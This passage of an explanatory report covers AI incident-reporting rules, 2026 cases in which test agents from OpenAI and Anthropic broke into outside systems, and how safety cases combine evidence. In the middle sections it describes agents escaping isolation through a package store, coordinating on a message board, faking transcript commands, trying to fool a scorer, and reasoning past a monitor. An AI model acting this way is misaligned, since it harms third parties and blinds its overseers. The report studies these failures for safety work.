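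| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | No duty to publish individual reports | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major infrastructure disruption and violations of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish | Yes, since August 2025 |
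| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, defined in the same way | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive | National authorities | No duty to publish | In practice from December 2027 at the earliest, after the EU postponed its high-risk rules |
| US crash-reporting order | Crashes involving automated driving | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for others | NHTSA | Individual crashes, with redactions | Yes, since 2021 |

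The definitions exclude many events that people would want to know about. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Intrusions by AI agents into other companies' computers may not qualify either. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even the EU's broader definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. They also point out that the EU's reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine them.

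Secrecy has some justification. A report on a new way to steal model weights could help other thieves, and companies may be franker with officials than with the public. But officials could publish counts and short descriptions without such details, as NHTSA does for crashes. To calculate an incident rate, they would also need to know how many people had used the system and for what, even if they received every report of a serious incident.

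### How aviation learns from near misses

These duties apply mainly after something has gone badly wrong, but airlines also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

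The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and close calls to NASA, because many of them didn't trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can take away their licences. NASA removes identifying details, warns the industry about urgent hazards, and puts reports in a public database. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or anyone found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

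These reports don't show how often incidents happen, because reporting is voluntary and an increase in one month may only mean that more people wrote in. They are useful for their detail. A pilot can explain why an instruction was confusing, whereas a crash investigator may have to work that out after everyone involved has died.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose something similar for AI. Developers would report incidents and near misses to government, and to other developers that also contribute. Companies would have a reason to take part, because those that didn't report couldn't learn from their rivals' reports, but a company with a serious problem to hide might still prefer to stay out.

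Records of near misses could also help with the missing denominators. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests that companies log failures that a person or safeguard caught in time. If a company recorded 1,000 dangerous actions by an AI agent in 10 million tasks and its safeguards stopped 990, officials could estimate how often the agent fails (one task in 10,000) and how often the safeguards fail (1%). They could not estimate either rate from a public list of only the ten actions that got through.

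The protection that makes pilots willing to report would be harder to copy. A pilot's report usually concerns one person's mistake, while an AI near miss may reveal a fault in a product worth billions of dollars, and an employee who knows about it may have signed a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to officials, but a confidential system would also have to accept reports of small mistakes that nobody would call whistleblowing. It would need an operator that can't punish the people who report and doesn't sell AI, just as NASA, which runs the pilots' reporting system, neither licenses pilots nor runs an airline.

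## The agent incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, in one case at least six months before anyone noticed.

| Incident | Date | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Affected organisations knew | Public knew | Lag to the public |
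|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Three Claude models break into three organisations | April at the earliest | Anthropic | 24 July | Two from 27 July; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's systems | January | Anthropic | August | After Anthropic's discovery in August | 9 September | 7 to 8 months |

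Most of the dates come from the companies' own reports, but the last is from Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three Claude intrusions. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of an exercise and took data from it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 knocked its target offline and then attacked an outside machine.

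On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, whereas the models in Anthropic's own tests got it by mistake.

All these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, which developers run before release to find out which safeguards a model needs. Other testers have since checked their own records. METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

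Developers can't rely on victims to report incidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing. A lack of complaints therefore gives a developer little reason to conclude that its agents have harmed nobody.

### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which an agent must get the flag by using a particular flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. But they could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network, and they discovered they could use it to leave each other messages. They also found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet.

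In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board on Artifactory, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating through Artifactory. The staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had made Artifactory crash, responders found that the agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took that copy of Artifactory offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and later exploited another flaw that nobody had known about.

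Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. Incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, even though some of their colleagues had seen it. This is strong evidence against any claim that OpenAI would have quickly noticed a harm and stopped it at that time.

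Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI learned of its role after an alert on 19 July about a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation.

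OpenAI told the public the next day and added details over the following weeks. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by mid-August OpenAI had added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that Astra, its next model, was not involved. The technical report then disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra, with different later training, had regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July. It also gave the extent of the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents had run their own code on 41 of the company's dataset-server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

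### What outside investigators could examine

Hugging Face could study what the agents did on its own systems, but only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research were the first outsiders to publish an analysis of that reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

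OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search would tend to miss agents that used the board for other things. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, some of which were also in the first set. To check for gaps, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

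The investigators were less certain that the records were accurate. Some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while running another, and at least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained faked commands. The fakes they found were obvious, small-scale tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system holding the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied its contents. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but they can't rule it out.

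Another weakness was the investigators' use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model, and the rest were instances of an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol failed to spell out that this was deceptive.

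OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to leave out some of the most important questions, including how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread and how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reported that METR had called for outsiders to examine the causes in training after such incidents, and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's own partial explanation is that it had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, at a time when models in training could reach the message board and the internet.

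### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Early accounts described the break-in as an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

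Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents no longer needed to steal answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. For many of them, no intended way existed, as ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get round.

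The difference affects what developers should do. Moving the answers somewhere safer might have prevented the attack if the agents had been trying to get them. But if the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, they would still have had a reason to attack anything that might reveal how the scorer worked, including the developer's own systems.

The investigators inferred the motive mostly from the agents' written reasoning, which can be misleading. It is somewhat more credible than usual here because the agents tried hard to disguise their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, which they seemed to assume the scorer would ignore. They wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but they joined in because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board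 for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

### The intrusion that Anthropic's search missed

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began looking for similar incidents. It used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents within a day.

In August, Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR's planned outside investigation. It was in a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access but that the internal search had missed. The staff found this gap before METR had published anything about it.

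Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from hacking tests, other evaluations, training and elsewhere. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

A search like this can prove that an incident happened, because people can read the transcript and ask the victim, but it is much harder to prove that there were no others. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the search. A search with a 47% chance of catching any one incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of incidents. The test is weaker still because Anthropic already knew about all four when it ran the search.

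The first search found three incidents, and the second found the same three plus one more. The capture-recapture method used for incident databases would therefore estimate the total at four (3 × 4 / 3). But the method requires independent searches, and Anthropic ran both of these using AI models, so an incident that was hard to recognise in one search was probably hard to recognise in the other.

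The result is better evidence that there were not many further incidents than that there were not one or two. If the search catches half of all serious incidents, it would miss a single further incident half the time, but it would miss all of five further incidents only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

The search is hard to check by hand. Reading 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one a minute would take about 77 working years, and the runs in the four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic therefore depends on AI reviewers, which the model under review can mislead. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was a simulation. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The wider search did find this incident, so it evidently worked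 better than the monitor, but it could have missed an intrusion with an equally persuasive explanation.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published a report on these incidents yet.

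### Whether the test or the model was at fault

In July Anthropic judged that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. On this view, the models did what the exercise asked and attacked real companies because they thought the companies were part of it.

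Anthropic backed away from this view in September, writing that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The change is based largely on experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted a model from a point in its transcript, sometimes after editing what it had seen. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to have come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised the results of only 1% of its actions as real.

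If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. The researchers tested this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. It always abandoned that route when a line in its results stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, though in 22% of those reruns it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

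The other models responded to different things:

| Model | What it seemed to think | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but was part of the exercise | A note saying that access was prohibited |
| Internal research model | The internet was a complete replica | Text inserted into its reasoning saying that the target was real, or permission to give up when its target went offline |

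The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it from doing so. A working way to quit might well have prevented that incident. The design of the test explains much of what happened with these models, but it explains less for Mythos 5, whose behaviour barely changed as it became more willing to admit that its surroundings might be real.

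The reruns also undermined a reason Anthropic gave in July for cautious optimism about its newest models. The internal research model had recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When researchers restarted the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic now thinks the original decision to stop may have been luck.

These experiments have limits. AI graders classified most of the answers, the edited transcripts couldn't reproduce the original conditions exactly, and earlier attacks in a transcript may have made the model more likely to continue attacking. Anthropic also tried to detect hidden doubts in Mythos 5's internal state, but considers the results inconclusive. Still, the company had good reason to prefer its original explanation, which makes its move away from that explanation more believable.

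OpenAI's position moved in the same direction. In July it stressed that its models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A configuration mistake is a weaker excuse here than in Anthropic's case, because OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws to reach the internet. Still, OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they could leave each other messages because they shared a copy of Artifactory.

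METR's investigators revised their findings twice as OpenAI gave them more data. They didn't judge whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, which was outside their agreed scope. METR's president, Chris Painter, later discussed patterns in agent risks across the industry in written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. A week after that, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

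Neither company found that a model had pursued a goal of its own beyond the task, and METR's investigators also traced the attack to the agents' attempts to pass their tests. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents, and this is probably right. But the models' behaviour also mattered, because the mistake in the test gave them an opportunity without determining what they did with it. A person hired to test a company's locks who went through a neighbour's open door and took papers would be at fault even if the client had given the wrong address.

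### What earlier tests had foreseen

Testers had already seen much of this behaviour in milder forms. On 26 June, the day OpenAI's agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested. One trick METR described, hiding code in a submission to reveal how the grader worked, closely resembles what agents did on the message board two weeks later. In May, METR had warned that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small operations without permission.

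Anthropic's system cards contained similar warnings. Claude Fable 5 had justified and carried out price fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. Anthropic regards the real intrusions as more severe cases of the same failings.

Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not predict how severe the behaviour would be. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. It is now adding tests with impossible tasks, thousands of steps and several agents at once.

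Some of the behaviour would have been easy to find before Mythos 5 existed by testing older models. Anthropic later gave eight models tasks they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sealed environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the older models, tried to escape in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Anthropic also had a small warning about Mythos 5 itself. It had trained two versions, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within normal variation and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released the version without the exercises and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such exercises reasoned in a less biased way.

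Cooperation among hundreds of agents was harder to anticipate, and it is still hard to reproduce. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its eight released models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that a habit of cheating makes such attacks more likely, though the simulation left out most of the original's complexity. The released models' results are also weak evidence of safety, because they included Mythos 5, which had already attacked real systems.

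### When the safety test causes the harm

Testers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, so the incidents don't show how often the same models would attack anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic found that its usual filters for blocking hacking requests would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. A separate system that reviews an agent's actions would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that model's attack looked like a normal exercise. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

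The companies ran these tests of their safeguards themselves, using attacks they already knew about, so the results probably overstate how well the safeguards would handle a new attack. They also don't help with the next round of hacking tests, which will again run with some protections off. Anthropic has added monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its agents' environment and, at first, blocked all the agents' outgoing connections.

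Stricter isolation may also weaken the evidence from these tests, because a model can recognise a sealed environment more easily. Anthropic has asked for a wider discussion of how much internet access tests should allow. Meanwhile, it suggests telling the model exactly which systems it may attack, a simple precaution missing from all four of its own exercises.

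## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Tests, company statements, audits and incident reports each cover part of a safety claim, so someone has to judge what they show together. Engineers in older safety-critical industries do this by writing a safety case, and AI developers have begun to do the same.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as that releasing a certain model will not let amateurs break into hospital networks in the next six months. Smaller claims support it, for example that the model can't plan such an attack, that the company's filters would block requests for help with one, and that staff would notice an attack and cut off the user. Each smaller claim rests on its own evidence, such as the results of hacking tests, a red team's attempts to beat the filters, and the time staff took to respond in drills.

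The authors also have to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Tests on simulated networks are informative about hospitals only if the simulations resemble hospital networks. If someone doubts that they do, the authors should record the doubt next to the claim it affects. They can then collect more evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt and explain why. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, calls such a doubt a "defeater", because the claim may fail if the doubt is justified.

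### Anthropic's case on misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) covers the dangers of misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model acts on aims or tendencies its developer didn't intend. The section on misalignment is the closest to a formal safety case. It mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily.

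Anthropic's top claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low, up from "very low" in February. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to the recent incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems.

The top claim has eight other claims under it. Some of them distinguish pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations.

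| Anthropic's claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of whether a model can cause harm without anyone noticing |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Behavioural tests and incident records |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments, a review of the training, and an alignment assessment |
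| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Behavioural tests in many different situations |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Tests of safeguards, and records of how they worked in use |
| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Tests of the same safeguards against a model that consistently works against them |
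| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | Expert review, and a check for incidents that nobody had predicted |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Evidence that nobody could secretly tamper with a model's training |

Claims 5 and 6 depend largely on how well Anthropic monitors its models and blocks harmful actions. Anthropic considers the kinds of misalignment in Claim 5 less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of its models than through its own use.

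Claim 3 probably matters most. If a model is misaligned in almost everything it does and nobody knows, the remaining protection is the mitigation in Claim 6, which Anthropic calls only "somewhat likely". Suppose that means 60%. If the chance of such misalignment is 1%, the chance that it exists and the safeguards would fail to contain it is 0.4%. If the chance of misalignment is really 10%, the combined chance is 4%.

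Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments. Based on its experience with earlier models, it judges unknown severe pervasive misalignment to be unlikely. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience with adversarially designed training processes, and also based on how it trained these particular models. Based on its alignment assessment of the finished models, it judges it "unlikely". From these four moderate judgements, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

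An error in Claim 1 could undermine several of the other claims. A model that was very good at acting covertly might behave well throughout the alignment assessment and then also evade the monitors. Anthropic lists this possibility first among four limitations. The second is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. The other two are that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

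A safety case also has to change when its evidence changes. On 9 September, less than four weeks after publishing this case, Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion and gave a less favourable explanation of the first three. Claims 2 and 7 in particular need re-examining as a result.

### What METR's review adds

METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. In May, METR had similarly accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research but found the evidence inadequate.

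Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less to work with in October than METR often has. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they say they relied solely on the text of Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied material besides its drafts. METR also had extensive non-public data when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

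METR's reviewers saw only the text, so their agreement is useful support for Anthropic's reasoning but does little to show that the underlying evidence is accurate or complete.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all its conclusions. A veto doesn't make favourable findings less informative if the reviewers would have written the same thing without it. It does harm if reviewers soften a criticism because they fear a veto, or if no review appears and the public can't tell whether the company blocked a harsh one. METR published some criticism, which suggests that Anthropic will tolerate at least that much.

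### Why evidence can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a developer gives a model two tests, and each test misses 30% of unsafe systems. If the misses are independent, only 9% of unsafe systems will be missed by both tests (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that 20% of unsafe systems recognise tests and behave well in both. Each test still misses 30% overall, so it must miss 12.5% of the other unsafe systems (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). Together the two tests miss:

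0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%

The developer would make the same mistake with a longer series of tests, only worse:

| Number of tests | Unsafe systems that pass all, if misses are independent | Unsafe systems that pass all, if 20% recognise every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% |

Adding more tests of this kind cannot bring the last column below 20%. A test that is worse on its own but has a different weakness would help much more. For example, a test that examines a model's internal state might miss half of all unsafe systems, whether or not they recognise tests. Adding it to the first two tests would cut the joint miss rate from 21% to about 11%, while adding a third test of the original kind would cut it only to 20.2%.

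The error also affects how confident a reader should be. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident that a system is safe, and safe systems always pass. If the tests are independent, two passes should leave about a 2% chance that the system is unsafe. With the shared weakness, they should leave about 5%.

These calculations apply to checks that back each other up, but some claims in a safety case must all be true. If a case needs ten claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, assuming they are independent. Here, a shared cause of failure can make the case stronger. The chance that all ten are true rises to 95% if they can only fail together, and falls to 50% if no two can fail together.

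Authors who don't know how the claims in a safety case depend on each other can still add up the chances that each claim is false. If ten claims each have a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 50%. That bound is often disappointingly high, but it doesn't rely on an unchecked assumption that the claims are independent.

### What different kinds of evidence share

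Evidence that looks varied may share a source of error, and the most important one is often the model itself. If Mythos 5 behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its good results can mislead Anthropic, an outside tester and a government institute. Developers also use AI models to grade tests, monitor agents and search old transcripts. The misalignment section includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude might spot a weak argument people had missed, but if the models share a fault that makes them defend claims that they are safe, its approval would be very weak evidence.

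The four arguments for Claim 3 overlap. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and it presumably checked them with many of the same methods it used in its latest alignment assessment. A flaw that those methods miss could survive several generations of models. Examining the training depends less on how a model behaves in tests, so it is a better backup than another behavioural test, but Anthropic concludes from that examination only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

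Another shared cause is the company's data. A system card, a risk report and an outside review may all contain the same number because Anthropic supplied it each time, so together they provide only one observation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, viewed the August report as moderately good news, provided Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. METR's text-only review could not rule out such an omission, but a reviewer who could search the company's records might have.

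A contractor can also introduce the same error into several evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that the same outside partner built the evaluations behind all four intrusions, so they can't be counted as four independent signs of how often testers in general mistakenly give a model internet access. They are better evidence of how the models behave once they have that access, although the similar instructions may have made the models behave more alike.

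The same reasoning applies to safeguards. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, wants AI companies to work with "layers of redundancy", as nuclear plants and airports do (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Two layers give less protection than they seem to if the same trick defeats both. For example, a false explanation in a model's reasoning could get past both a monitor that reads the reasoning and a second monitor that reads a summary of it.

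### The Nimrod safety case

Older industries have learned that a safety case can create false confidence. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had missed the key dangers, and BAE had left about 40% of the hazards it listed open. Haddon-Cave found that people had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this when they should have looked for reasons the aircraft might be unsafe.

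AI developers could easily do the same. A company usually writes a safety case because it wants to release or keep using a model, so its staff have a reason to stop looking for evidence once they have enough to support that decision. Anthropic's argument from experience with earlier models also resembles the one from the Nimrod's thirty years of flying. It has the further weakness that each new model differs from the last, and AI models gain new abilities more often than the Nimrod did.

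Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to remind authors to look for risks, and to make them succinct and easy to understand. Anthropic's misalignment section runs to more than 60 pages, so a weak step could easily go unnoticed. But a much shorter version might have left out the sub-claims that let outsiders find the weak steps.

A company can also reduce the bias by commissioning the opposing case that Clymer and colleagues suggest. It could plant errors in a draft and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only three out of ten, their approval of the final version is weak evidence that it is sound.

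### Putting a number on confidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a safety case usually makes a yes-or-no claim, such as that a system doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk, but a person deciding on a release also needs to know how likely the claim is to be true. The paper applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model can't help with cyber misuse. It separates whether the argument is logically sound and complete from how strongly one should believe its top claim, two questions that people often confuse.

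Critics doubt that anyone can justify a figure for the second question. There are no long records of similar models to count, and experts may choose numbers that lead to the answer they already favour. The paper reports that producing such numbers was challenging. It also describes using language models as a panel of experts who revise their estimates after seeing each other's reasons. This makes the process easier to repeat, but similar models may agree because they share blind spots.

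Rough numbers can still be useful if nobody mistakes them for measurements. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its filters don't work at 1% and the chance that its tests don't resemble real attacks at 15%. Another month spent improving the filter test could remove at most one percentage point of doubt, so the developer should spend it on the second problem. If a different expert puts the two chances at 10% and 12%, the developer has found a disagreement worth investigating. The paper argues that probabilities can help a developer see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough work.

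A figure of 99.9% confidence that a system won't cause a catastrophe is far more precise than the evidence allows. Even if every step of the safety case seems sound, its authors may have misunderstood the problem. If there is a 2% chance that the argument has a serious mistake nobody has noticed, it can't by itself support 99.9% confidence, no matter how good the individual tests are.

### Hazards that nobody listed

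A safety case can leave out doubts because nobody thought of them. Before July, a safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests might well have covered agents escaping to the internet, but it would have been less likely to cover hundreds of agents exchanging messages through a software store to work out how to fool a scorer.

A hazard missing from a safety case can be mundane. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. The company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. A red team testing how well the filters worked could have found them excellent without discovering that they were off for those chats.

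Anthropic's Claim 7, that its threat modelling is sufficient, makes the assumption of completeness explicit, so reviewers can at least challenge it. Two teams could test this assumption by listing hazards separately and using capture-recapture to estimate how many both had missed. The estimate would probably be too low, as it is for incident databases, because teams from the same field tend to overlook the same hazards.

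Developers can also choose precautions that don't depend on predicting the exact hazard. An agent without internet access can't attack a distant company by any method, including one nobody has thought of. A short expiry date on the safety case also limits how long an unknown mistake can last.

### A safety case before training continues

Developers have usually published their safety arguments when they release a model, which can be too late because models can pose risks during testing and internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily while it was unavailable to customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring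 a safety case before a frontier training run could continue.

The rule would make a developer justify the risk while stopping is still possible. But the developer would have to argue about a model that keeps changing. Tests of last week's version are weaker evidence about next week's, particularly if abilities can appear suddenly. The safest approach would be to claim "cannot" only for a short stretch of training, then test the model again, and to rely more on isolation and monitoring that would hold even if the model were more capable than expected.

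The result would also depend on who decides whether the case is good enough. A paused run leaves expensive computers idle while competitors carry on, so a company's own staff would face great pressure to find the case convincing. An outside reviewer with the power to keep the run paused would face less pressure, but would need enough access to check the underlying evidence as well as the written case.
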